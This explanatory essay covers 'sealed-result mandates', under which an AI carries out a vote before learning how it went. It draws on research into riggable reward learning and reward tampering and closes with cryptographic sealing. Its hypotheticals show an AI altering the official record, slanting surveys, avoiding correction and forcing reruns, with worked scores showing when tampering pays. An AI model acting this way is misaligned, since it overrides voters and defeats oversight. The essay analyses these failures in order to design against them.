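# Sealed-result mandates: AI that acts before it learns how a vote it must carry out was decided

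## What is a sealed-result mandate, and why keep a decided vote from the AI?

A sealed-result mandate is a binding instruction to an artificial intelligence (AI) system to carry out a collective decision, given after people have voted but before the system learns which option won. Nobody can change the count, but the system has work to do from the first day. Until someone discloses the result, it has to act in ways that are defensible whichever option won.

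Suppose an assembly has voted on whether to turn a valley into a reservoir or a forest reserve, and has put an AI in charge of the site. The assembly keeps the result sealed for twelve months. During that time the AI orders surveys, hires contractors, talks to residents and decides which ground to clear, without knowing which option won.

### From the vote to the opening

The scheme has three stages. First, the assembly votes and fixes the outcome so that no one, including the AI, can alter it. During the interim, the AI already acts but does not know the result. At the opening, a custodian discloses the result to the AI under the agreed procedure, and the AI carries out the winning option. The seal is whatever keeps the result unreadable and unalterable until the opening, such as a safe, a trusted official or a cryptographic method.

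A sealed-result mandate resembles two more familiar arrangements. In one, an assembly votes, announces the result and only then switches the AI on, so the AI has a clear order and never has to act without knowing the result. In the other, the assembly switches the AI on first and votes a year later, and the AI is bound to whatever the voters choose. The AI's conduct during that year can influence the vote. It could publish a cost estimate slanted toward the project it can finish more easily, let part of the site decay, or argue with the voters.

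The Oscars follow the same timetable as a sealed-result mandate, with people in place of the AI. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences scheduled final voting for 26 February to 5 March 2026 and the ceremony for 15 March, according to its *98th Oscars Nominations Announced*. The Academy says that once the accountants have counted the ballots, only two PricewaterhouseCoopers partners know the results until presenters open the envelopes on stage. Everyone else has to prepare for every possible winner. The Academy's *A Brief History of the Oscar* (2026) explains that it doesn't know in advance how many statuettes it will hand out, because ties and shared prizes are possible, and that it returns the surplus to its vault. The foundry makes a nameplate for each potential winner, and only the winners' plates survive, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Here's how the valued Oscar statuettes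 are created* reported. With ten nominees for Best Picture and five in each of the other 23 categories, the 2026 awards would call for at least 125 plates to name some two dozen winners. Engraving extra nameplates is cheap, but preparing a valley for every possible result would cost much more.

### The envelope

The idea developed from a thought experiment in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined that someone describes a set of values in writing, seals the description in an envelope and gives a machine the single final goal of realising those values as fully as it can. The machine has not read the description, so it can only form hypotheses about the contents from what it knows about people and what they tend to write, and assign a probability to each.

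Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, considered how such a machine behaves in the meantime. The machine keeps one goal throughout and revises only its guesses about what the goal contains. It gives each candidate set of values a weight, say 3 per cent for one and 17 per cent for another, and acts on the weighted average. Petersen added that the machine would have little incentive to harm people along the way, since it would think it fairly likely that harming them would violate the goals in the envelope.

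A description of somebody's values very likely has some bearing on whether a machine may hurt people, but a vote between two construction projects in a valley settles only which one the assembly prefers. Neither result would include anything about the families who live by the river, so a sealed-result mandate needs its ordinary legal and safety limits from some other source. The vote is easier in another respect, because the AI has to weigh only two hypotheses instead of every set of values a person might write down, and it knows the date when its uncertainty will end.

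Bostrom also saw that the goal has to refer to the paper as it stood at a particular time. Otherwise the machine could do best by replacing the paper with one that is easier to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the same distinction with three instructions, each about a "reward", meaning a rule for scoring the machine's performance. If the machine is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot change that reward. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. The third instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the machine on. The machine could still put its own message in the envelope, but it could not learn from that message what would otherwise have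 been there.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the machine can shift the expected outcome by its own actions, as it can while the envelope is still empty. They call the process uninfluenceable if the machine can only uncover facts that its actions cannot change, as when the envelope was filled an hour ago. A sealed-result mandate works like the envelope filled an hour ago, but the paper inside records the result of a vote and the envelope has a fixed opening date.

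The copy is faithful only if the AI treats the disclosure at the opening as evidence of the vote rather than as its goal. *Superintelligence 21*, a summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, illustrates the difference with an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". A machine rewarded for hearing the word gains by making the owner say it, by whatever means. Tricking the owner doesn't help a machine that treats the word as evidence of something hidden that it cares about, because the trick only makes the owner's words worse evidence. Likewise, in the valley, a false announcement by the clerk would benefit an AI scored on the announcement but not one scored on the vote itself.

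Nobody appears to have deployed a sealed-result mandate, and no published proposal seems to combine its parts in this way. The closest formal work deals with machines that must act before they know their goal. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) calls it unrealistic to expect a machine to finish learning before it acts, because people would be unhappy with a household robot that would not bake a cake until it had learned how they wanted the walls painted. The robot has to act while staying able to pursue any of the candidate goals later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves, for one formal model of a machine assisting a human, that the best behaviour before the true goal is known balances what the machine can expect to achieve before it learns the goal against what it can expect to achieve afterwards. In one version, the machine has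 the same probability of learning the goal at every step, and that probability sets the balance. In a sealed-result mandate, a date on the assembly's calendar would replace that probability. The application to votes is an inference from this literature, and the figures for the valley below are illustrative.

### A reservoir or a forest reserve

Decision theory supplies terms for comparing what the AI might do in the meantime. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability, so an AI with a credence of 0.6 that the reservoir won thinks it somewhat more likely to have won than not. The expected value of an action (philosophers usually write "expected utility") is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to choose the action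 with the highest expected value.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who thinks there is a 0.6 probability of rain. Taking an umbrella scores 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home scores 10 if it's dry and 0 if it rains, for an expected score of 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

The AI in the valley has a similar choice. Its credence is 0.6 that the reservoir won the vote and 0.4 that the forest reserve did. If it starts one of the projects at once, it scores 100 if that project won and 0 if it lost. If it prepares the site for both projects and builds the winner after the result is unsealed, it scores 70. If it stands idle for the year and then builds the winner, it scores 50.

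| What the AI does in the interim | Score if the reservoir won | Score if the forest won | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the reservoir | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Starts the forest reserve | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Prepares for both, then builds the winner | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Waits idle, then builds the winner | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Knows the result from the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without the result, the AI does best to prepare for both outcomes. Its goal is result-dependent because the scores depend on which option actually won, so it gets no credit for building a good reservoir in a valley that the assembly voted to forest. The two zeros are a simplification and are probably too harsh on the forest option, since engineers can still flood a new reserve later but can't restore an old forest after flooding it.

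The exact scores matter as well as their order. In a second version of the umbrella case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the same ranking but scores the outcomes 4 (with the umbrella), 2 (wet) and 8 (dry and unencumbered). Leaving the umbrella at home now averages 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Similarly, in the valley case, if preparing for both projects scored 55 instead of 70, it would still rank below building the winner at once and above standing idle, but starting the reservoir, at 60, would become the better choice. Whoever drafts the mandate therefore has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another, which can't be learned from a vote for one option over the other.

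Not everyone accepts the rule of the highest average, either. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to given ends, and lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to it. In the valley, a cautious assembly might prefer a certain 55 to a gamble worth 60 on average, and an AI might have no better reason for a credence of 0.6 than for 0.5.

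### What secrecy adds to a vote already cast

An AI that knows the result scores 100 whichever option won, while one that doesn't know can guarantee at most 70. On these scores alone, the assembly should announce the result. A case for the seal has to rest on something the scores leave out. Much of what people might fear from an AI in this position doesn't justify a seal, because those problems are resolved once the vote is over, whether or not the AI knows the result.

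If an assembly worries that the AI will persuade voters to choose the easier project, it can finish voting before the AI starts and still announce the result. This works only if the rules don't allow a second vote before the work is complete. If they do, the AI has a reason to campaign again, whether or not the result is sealed. An assembly that fears pressure on individual voters needs a secret ballot, which hides who voted for what but still allows the total to be published.

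Keeping the result secret is useful because some of the work the AI does before it learns the result ought to be impartial. Suppose the AI commissions a survey of the valley floor, where a rare orchid may grow. If it knows that the reservoir won, the orchid is an obstacle, and the AI has a reason to look less hard. An AI that still gives the forest a 40 per cent chance of having won is worse off with a careless survey, because it may need to know exactly what grows there. The same holds when it values land or takes evidence from residents.

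Sealing the result also helps protect objectors. Between a vote and its execution, the losing side can often still appeal, claim compensation or seek an amendment to the plans. An AI that knows who lost can sign the contracts and fell the trees before anyone files a complaint, when it is too late for one to matter. Without the result, it doesn't know whose complaint to forestall, and it risks a score of 0 by felling the trees.

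How useful this is depends on who else doesn't know the result. If the assembly hides the count from everybody, nobody knows they have lost, and objections begin only when the result is unsealed. The seal has still been useful, because it kept the valley intact until that day. If the members know the result and only the AI does not, opponents can organise during the year, but any AI that follows the news can then tell from their campaign against the reservoir how the vote went.

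A further argument for sealing the result, that an AI in doubt will keep consulting people while one with a clear order would stop, is weaker than it seems. Residents can no longer change the result, so asking them which project to build would only give the AI clues about how the vote went. Their views on where an access road should run, or which graves the builders must move, stay useful after the AI knows the result. Announcing the result and requiring the AI to consult residents would therefore achieve most of the same benefit.

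One alternative is for the assembly to announce the result and forbid the AI to act on it for twelve months. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has tried something close to both this and a sealed result. In the first year of its awards, it announced the winners three months before the ceremony. For the next decade, it gave newspapers the results in advance, on the understanding that they would publish them at eleven o'clock on the night of the ceremony. In 1940 the *Los Angeles Times* printed the winners in its evening edition, which guests could read on their way in, and the following year the Academy switched to sealed envelopes.

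A rule that tells an AI to disregard a result it knows is much harder to check than a newspaper embargo, which forbids one public act. The AI might break the rule by doing a thinner survey or by routing an access road towards the dam site, and each of these has an innocent explanation. If the AI doesn't know the result, it cannot tilt its work towards it, and no inspector has to judge its reasons. This seems the best argument for sealing the result rather than simply forbidding the AI to act on it.

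However, this argument depends on how uncertain the AI is about the result. The AI in the valley has a credence of 0.6 because the vote was hard to call. If speeches, polls and past elections had put it at 0.9, starting the reservoir would have an expected value of 90, well above the 70 for preparing both projects, and the AI would behave much as if someone had told it the result. With these payoffs, the AI starts on the likely winner straight away whenever its credence is above 0.7, even though the result is still sealed.

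## Does a vote already cast put the AI's goal beyond its influence?

An AI that starts work after a vote has closed cannot change how anybody voted, but it may still be able to change its own goal, depending on how the mandate ties the goal to the vote. If the mandate refers to the ballots as people cast them, the goal is already fixed. If it refers to whatever a clerk will read out in twelve months, the AI may be able to change the goal by influencing what the clerk reads.

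Armstrong and colleagues define riggable and uninfluenceable learning exactly enough for someone drafting a mandate to check it against the definitions.

### How an agent's actions get into its goal

In the model, an agent alternates between taking an action and observing something for a fixed number of turns. The complete sequence of actions and observations is called a history, *h*. A reward function *R* gives each history a score. A learning process is a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function once the history is complete, written P(*R* | *h*). In the valley, the history would be everything the AI did and saw during the year, and the learning process would convert it into a probability that the AI ought to build the reservoir.

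The difficulty is that the agent produces half of its own history. A learning process is uninfluenceable only if some fixed rule P(*R* | *μ*) gives the probability of each reward function from the environment *μ* alone. An environment here means a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent can't see which environment it is in, so it has to infer this from its history:

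P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*), summed over every possible environment *μ*

The agent's actions affect only P(*μ* | *h*), which is its knowledge of the world. They leave P(*R* | *μ*) alone.

Unriggability is a weaker condition than uninfluenceability. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of plan doesn't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes.

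The paper's example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Banking is easier and scores 10, while medicine scores 1. The child's rule for learning never changes, but whether the child can manipulate it depends on what the parents would say.

Suppose the parents agree with each other, and the child thinks "banker" and "doctor" equally likely. Asking either parent then reveals a fact that existed before the question, so the learning is uninfluenceable.

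Now suppose each parent is equally likely to answer "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so it cannot rig the outcome, but it can still influence it. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking her makes banking the correct career and asking him makes medicine correct, so no fact about the family alone determines which career is correct.

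A child who knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, so the learning is riggable. Even if asking the mother loses the child one point under either career, the child still asks her, because her answer would bring 9 points after the loss and the father's would bring only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent whose learning is unriggable never prefers a plan that is certain to do worse under every goal it might learn.

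Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong, as their chess example shows. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent scores when its own side wins. Before the flip, it may swap the goals so that it scores when the other side wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An AI in the valley could do the same after an evenly balanced vote if it could swap the labels on the two possible results. Each project would still be equally likely to become its goal, but the AI would always build the one that lost. It would have a reason to swap the labels if, say, voters tended to choose the reservoir after dry years, when a reservoir is slowest to fill.

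The paper proves that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average goal. In the child's case, however, the counterpart needs goals such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent would recommend. An assembly that wants one of two projects built can't use goals like that, so a sealed-result mandate must itself meet the stricter condition of being uninfluenceable.

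### What the manipulation looks like in practice

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child's problem on a small grid, four squares by three. Money worth 10 to a banker lies just north of the starting square, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor lies just south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward.

The researchers compared two agents. The standard agent takes its goal from the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it gives the two careers equal weight. The counterfactual agent works like the envelope defined by what somebody would have written if nobody had switched the machine on. Its goal is whatever it would have learned by following a fixed route straight to the mother, so the correct career is the one she names or would name. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning, a method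 that estimates by trial and error how much reward follows from each action in each situation, and ran each set-up 1,000 times. The scores below rate each agent's best plan against the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
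| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case both agents end up with the money, but the standard agent makes a pointless trip to the mother and back. It can already predict that she will say "banker", but its goal doesn't change until she says it. An AI in the valley with the same defect would insist on a ceremony to confirm a result it had already worked out.

The second case is more serious. The standard agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", which would give it the less rewarding goal, so it asks neither and walks to the money. It scores 4.9 on its own half-and-half goal, but it has wasted a turn if judged by the mother's answer.

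When the agent can't predict the answers, it asks the father because he is closer, and expects to score 5.2. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent collects the wrong object, which lowers its true average score to 2.45. The two agents behave alike only when the parents are certain to agree.

The grid is small enough to work out the best plan by hand, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often large AI systems would behave this way. But it shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these plans without any hint that manipulation is possible. The faults came entirely from how the designers had defined the goal, and the agents had no wish to deceive anyone.

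### Three ways to word the mandate

The valley figures show how much depends on the wording. The AI's credence that the reservoir won is still 0.6, and each plan scores as before. Suppose also, for now, that the AI could alter the official record with certainty and without penalty.

| Goal in the mandate | Prepare for both | Start the reservoir | Start the reservoir and alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
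| Carry out the option that won the vote | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Serve the reservoir with weight 0.6 and the forest with weight 0.4 | 42 | 60 | 60 |
| Carry out whatever the record says at the opening | 70 | 60 | 100 |

The first wording gives the AI a goal that depends on the result, and the AI prepares for both projects. Altering the record would gain it no more than a false announcement by the clerk would.

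*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of design direct learning. The agent pursues the goal its users actually have and treats whatever they tell it as evidence about that goal. Under three assumptions, such an agent has a reason to interfere with the evidence only if doing so makes it more informative. It therefore has a reason to want the result early, but no reason to falsify it.

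One assumption, however, is that the information from users affects the world only through the agent's own actions. That is unlikely to hold for a public vote. An announcement that the reservoir won would move land prices, bring in contractors and perhaps start a protest, and the AI might benefit from changing the announcement's timing or terms. It would then have a reason to interfere even though it could not change its goal.

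The second wording gives the AI a fixed-mix goal, which uses the same numbers, 0.6 and 0.4. In the result-dependent goal, they are the AI's beliefs about the vote, which the opening replaces with certainty. Here they are weights in the goal itself, so the opening doesn't change them. A finished reservoir scores 0.6 times 100, or 60, whatever the voters chose. If the AI first spends a year preparing for both, it will still build the reservoir afterwards, because that has the larger weight, but it will score 0.6 times 70, or 42. It therefore starts the reservoir on the first day and ignores the opening.

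A fixed-mix goal is uninfluenceable by the definition above, because nothing the AI does can change it. Being uninfluenceable rules out manipulation, but it doesn't ensure that the goal depends on the vote at all, so a drafter has to check that separately.

Under the third wording, the AI starts the reservoir and makes sure the record reads "reservoir" at the opening. It scores 100 on its own goal, although there is only a 60 per cent chance that the assembly chose the reservoir. It doesn't need to read the record first, since it can write "reservoir" over either result. A seal that hides the result but doesn't protect it from changes would not stop the AI.

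The AI also doesn't need to be sure of success. If an attempt to alter the record works with probability *s*, and a failed attempt carries no penalty, the plan scores 60 + 40*s*. This beats preparing for both when *s* is above 0.25. Penalties for getting caught would raise that threshold, but an AI under the first wording would have no reason to make the attempt, however likely it was to succeed.

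Everitt and colleagues use another grid to illustrate the general problem. In it, an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. It earns the most by covering its view with fakes and then visiting the goal area. The reward depends on the image, just as the third wording depends on the record.

### Why an AI might avoid the answer

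In a fourth possible design, which could easily arise by accident, the AI holds the 60:40 mixture as its goal during the interim and adopts the winning option at the opening. This goes wrong if the AI uses the mixture to judge what it will do after the opening, even though the switch sounds like ordinary learning.

Stuart Armstrong worked through this problem in an earlier post, *Cake, or death!* In his example, an agent considers two goals equally likely to be right. Under one, it gets a point for every cake it makes, and under the other, a point for every death it causes. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and without losing any points, it can first ask its programmer which goal is right.

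If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which its half-and-half mixture values at 1.5. If it asks, it expects to hear "cake" half the time and make one cake, which the mixture values at 0.5. The rest of the time it expects to hear "death" and cause three deaths, which the mixture values at 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average. The agent therefore prefers not to ask, even though asking would use no resources and would tell it what it ought to do.

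The fix is to score each outcome by the goal that is correct in the world where it happens. In the world where the programmer says "cake", a cake is worth a full point, and in the other world three deaths are worth three points. Asking now therefore scores 2 points on average, so the agent asks.

The same mistake in the valley would give the AI a reason to finish building before anyone opens the envelope. Suppose it prepares for both projects and then builds the winner. It has a 0.6 probability of building the reservoir, worth 42 under today's mixture, and a 0.4 probability of building the forest, worth 28. The average is 36.4, while starting the reservoir now and finishing it before the envelope is opened is worth 60. With the repaired scoring, preparing for both is worth 70, so the AI has no reason to rush.

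Everitt and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on whether an agent plans around the change in its goal. In their example, the agent starts with a mistaken reward for collecting rocks, and walking past its user would correct the reward to one for collecting diamonds. If the agent judges the future by its present reward and foresees that the correction would redirect its later actions, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its present reward would govern everything it does later, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, is corrected and collects diamonds.

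Armstrong's repair can fail if the agent works out the programmer's answer in advance but its goal changes only when it hears that answer. If the agent already knows the programmer would say "cake", asking brings 1 point and not asking still brings 1.5, so it stops asking. The same fault sent the standard agent in the grid past both parents to the money.

To fix this, the post proposes a rule that no action, including silence, may shift the agent's expected view of which goal is correct. Under this rule, an agent that can predict the answer must already believe it. A commenter argued that the problem disappears if a "world" includes what the programmer would say if asked, whether or not anyone asks.

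A past vote suits this solution well, because the assembly chose one project or the other even if nobody ever opens the envelope. The AI should therefore update its belief about the vote on every kind of evidence, including a leak or a telling remark from a member, and the official opening should have no special effect on its goal. This weakens the seal, because an AI that learns properly will also learn from leaks and remarks like these.

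### Which vote, and whose count?

Even if the goal is tied to the vote itself, "the vote" could mean the ballot papers, the tally sheet, the certificate in the safe or the announcement. In an honest election these all agree, so it is hard to teach an AI which one matters. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes this point about rewards. An agent that receives a large reward for doing something satisfactory may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and no observation can refute that conclusion. An AI trained on a thousand honest elections could likewise conclude that its job is to match the certificate, and nothing in the training data would contradict it.

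Naming the ballots in the mandate would help, provided the AI understands the words as the drafters did. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in their example, since a machine that learns by "asking a parent" needs definitions of both "asking" and "parent". They leave it unsolved.

An AI that cares about the ballots also has to judge how far to trust the clerk. It never observes the true result directly, so its designers have to tell it how reliable announcements are. Everitt and colleagues warn that direct learning is highly sensitive to such assumptions. Suppose the AI is 95% confident from opinion polls that the reservoir won, and its designers have told it that clerks announce the right result nine times in ten. If the clerk announces the forest, the AI will still give the reservoir a probability of about 68%. It will then build the reservoir, believing that it is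 carrying out the vote. Despite its faults, the third wording would have made the AI follow the clerk's announcement.

If counting continues after the AI starts work, the AI may be able to influence the tally. An AI that supplies the scanning equipment or schedules the staff who check signatures can affect the total without touching a ballot. The obvious precaution is to finish and certify the count before switching the AI on. If that is impossible, the mandate can refer to what a correct count would show, but somebody then has to keep the ballots intact so that a correct count remains possible.

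Ambiguous ballots raise the same problem as the example of the child and its two parents. Suppose the result depends on forty papers with marks in both boxes, and two officials would read them differently. If the AI knows how each official would rule and may choose where to send the papers, it can choose the result. If it doesn't know, it can't favour either project, but it may still pick the official who answers sooner, as the agent in the grid picked the father. An assembly can prevent both problems by settling the disputed papers before the interim, or at least by naming the official who will do so.

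Much the same applies to a rerun, since many voting rules allow a court or committee to annul a vote for irregularities. If the mandate covers "the result in force at the opening", an AI that expects to prefer the result of a second vote has a reason to find irregularities. Suppose it thinks the reservoir would win a rerun with probability 0.9. Starting the reservoir and forcing a new vote would score 90, compared with 70 for preparing under the old vote. A mandate that names the vote by its date removes this incentive, but it also binds the AI to a vote that a court may later have good reason to annul.

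### Voters who predicted the AI

Even a complete, correct and final count can depend on the AI, because the voters may have chosen with its expected behaviour in mind.

Suppose the developer demonstrated the AI before the vote, and in every trial it began dam works within a week. Some residents who preferred a forest might have voted for the reservoir because they thought a half-built dam in a forest reserve would be the worst outcome. If so, the AI's plan helped decide the vote because residents foresaw it, even though the AI did nothing to them during the interim.

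The definitions of Armstrong and colleagues don't cover the case where voters predict the AI's plan. In their model, the probability of each environment is the same whatever plan the agent chooses. When voters predict the plan, those probabilities vary with it, although nothing the AI does can change the vote. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which somebody has already filled a box according to a forecast of what the player will do, has the same structure.

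Whether this changes the AI's behaviour depends on how it reasons about its own choices. An AI that considers only what its actions can cause will regard the vote as fixed. Its credence stays at 0.6, starting the reservoir is worth 60, and it prepares for both outcomes. An AI that treats its own choice as evidence might reason that if it is the sort of system to start the reservoir at once, voters probably expected this and voted accordingly. If this reasoning raises its credence to 0.8, starting the reservoir is worth 80, and the AI starts it. The figures are invented, and the effect would be small unless the vote was close and voters knew the system well.

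A developer could also exploit the connection deliberately, by designing the AI to favour one project and advertising the fact. In a related warning, Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and note that an agent might otherwise want to change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

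One could try to remove the influence by using the third envelope, telling the AI to carry out the result that voters would have chosen if nobody had planned to use an AI. The goal would then be independent of anything voters expected from the AI. But the AI could end up planting a forest after a majority had voted for a reservoir, based on its own estimate of an election that never took place. That might be acceptable for a machine that is learning one owner's wishes, but it would defeat the purpose of holding a vote.

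A better remedy is to convince voters that the AI will prepare equally well for either project and then build the winner, so they have no reason to vote for anything except the project they prefer. The developer would have to commit to this publicly before the vote and show in trials that the system behaves that way.

### The price of a goal that cannot change

All these precautions settle questions before the AI begins work so that nothing it does later can reopen them, but they also make it harder for people to reopen them. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process humans can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the assembly has a procedure for revising the mandate, the AI can try to trigger it. The researchers conclude that much has to be settled rigorously in advance, and leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy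 to modify.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine the problems that arise when people change their minds. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can follow her first instruction or her second, and it isn't obvious which should prevail.

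"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. Judging the AI by people's final preferences lets it influence them freely, since it can persuade them to want whatever it has done. Judging it by their initial preferences removes the direct incentive to influence them, but can hold them to views they have since abandoned. A third option, much like the third envelope, uses the preferences people would have developed without the AI, but gives up any improvement the AI might have helped them make. All eight either encourage unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful.

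A sealed-result mandate commits the AI to the voters' initial preferences. This is reasonable for many decisions, because an assembly normally expects its votes to bind even people who later regret them, at least until it votes again. But it becomes a problem when the assembly does vote again. Suppose that six months into the interim a geologist finds a fault under the dam site, and the assembly decides by a large majority not to flood the valley. An AI whose goal is to carry out last spring's vote will treat the new decision as irrelevant to that goal, or at most as weak evidence of how people voted the first time.

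Everitt and colleagues suggest a way to soften this. An agent can learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process while planning as though nobody will ever replace that process. It then has no reason to prevent or cause a replacement, and its users can install a new process if the old one causes trouble. In the valley, the assembly could withdraw the mandate after the geologist's report and issue another, and the AI would have no reason to stop it. But the AI would not have prepared for the change either, and might already have blasted an access road through ground that the second vote was meant to protect.

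## How can a result be fixed yet unreadable, and how do seals fail?

An assembly that wants to seal a result for twelve months must ensure that nobody can read the result before the opening and that nobody can change it. Cryptographers call the first property hiding and the second binding. A note in the clerk's pocket hides the result, but the clerk can replace it with another note. A newspaper report is binding because thousands of copies exist, but anyone can read it.

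A locked safe keeps a result fixed and unreadable as long as the lock holds and the clerk is honest. If the clerk swaps the paper inside, nobody outside can tell. Cryptographic seals let the public detect a swap, and some also hide the result from the clerk.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the result

The simplest cryptographic seal uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that share a string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives strings of 256 bits (0s or 1s).

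Suppose the clerk hashes the word "reservoir" and publishes the string on the day of the vote. When the clerk announces "reservoir" twelve months later, anyone can hash the word and compare. Announcing "forest" would fail the same check, so the seal is binding. But it hides nothing from the AI, because there are only two possible results. The AI can learn which one it is by hashing either word and checking whether it matches the published string.

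The remedy is to hash the result together with a long random value, *r*, which the clerk keeps secret until the opening:

*c* = H(result, *r*)

The clerk publishes *c* now and discloses the result and *r* at the opening. To test a guess at the result, the AI also has to guess *r*. If *r* is an eight-digit number, the AI has 200 million combinations to try, which takes an ordinary computer minutes. If *r* is 256 random bits, a machine testing a billion billion values every second would need more than 10^51 years.

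No commitment of this kind can both hide the result perfectly and bind the clerk to it perfectly. If some value of *r* fits "reservoir" and another fits "forest", even a computer of unlimited power can't tell which result the clerk sealed, but a clerk with such a computer could find both values and announce either result. If only one result fits, the clerk can't cheat, but the same computer could work out which result was sealed. At least one of the two properties therefore depends on limits to what anyone can compute.

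A commitment also binds the clerk only to the result the clerk sealed, even if that result is wrong. The hash will still match at the opening, and only the ballots can reveal the error, so the assembly has to keep them. If the clerk loses *r*, the clerk can still say who won but can no longer prove that this was the sealed result.

### Adding up ballots without opening them

A hash commitment leaves at least one person who knows the result and could tell the AI. Encrypted voting can avoid this, because it can total the ballots without anyone reading them.

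Helios, an online voting system, fixes the result while it is still encrypted. According to *About the Helios System*, a guide from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the voter's browser encrypts each ballot before the voter casts it. When the poll closes, the system combines the encrypted ballots into one encrypted total, which a group of trustees then decrypt with their private keys.

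A toy version with three voters and three trustees shows how to add up votes that nobody can see. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The trustees choose the private keys 3, 4 and 2. Each raises 2 to the power of their key and publishes the answer, which gives 8, 16 and 4. Multiplying these gives the election's public key, 6.

A vote for the reservoir counts as 1 and a vote for the forest as 0. Each voter picks a secret random number *r* and publishes the two numbers in the last columns of the table.

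| | Vote | *r* | 2^*r* | 2^vote × 6^*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Second voter | 0 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Third voter | 1 | 3 | 8 | 18 |
| Product of the three | | | 12 | 16 |

Anyone can work out the bottom row from the published numbers. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the bottom row is an encryption of the sum of the votes. To decrypt it, each trustee raises 12 to the power of their private key, which gives 3, 13 and 6. The product of these is 4. Dividing 16 by 4 gives 4, which is 2², so two people voted for the reservoir. No trustee has disclosed a private key, and nobody has decrypted any individual ballot.

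Real systems use numbers far too large for anyone to find the keys by trial and error. As with the hash commitment, they need the random *r*, because without it the AI could encrypt a 0 and a 1 and compare the results with each ballot. Each ballot also needs a mathematical proof that it contains a permitted vote, because a voter could otherwise encrypt 50 instead of 1. The proof doesn't reveal which vote the ballot contains.

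Outsiders can do much of the checking. Carleton College's *Helios Cryptography* explains that anyone can recalculate the encrypted total and compare it with the published one. Helios also publishes each trustee's contribution to the decryption, with a proof that the trustee calculated it correctly. In a sealed-result mandate, the public could check the encrypted total on the day of the vote and the trustees' work a year later.

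In an ordinary election, encryption hides the votes until the poll closes, so that early totals can't sway people who have yet to vote. The trustees then decrypt the total as soon as they can. For a sealed-result mandate, they would wait twelve months. The same encryption works for this, because the encrypted total stays public but unreadable until enough trustees use their keys. The delay gives the trustees another year in which they could lose their keys or use them early. Decrypting the total early could no longer change the vote, but it would give the AI the result before it is supposed to have it.

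The same keys can also decrypt individual ballots. Helios lists encrypted ballots by voter, so anyone who breaks the encryption decades later could find out how each person voted. The ballots may need to stay secret for the voters' lifetimes, much longer than the year the result needs to stay hidden.

### A result that nobody could open

In Helios, the total can be decrypted only if every trustee takes part. A single honest trustee can therefore keep the result sealed, but one who carelessly loses a key can make it permanently unreadable.

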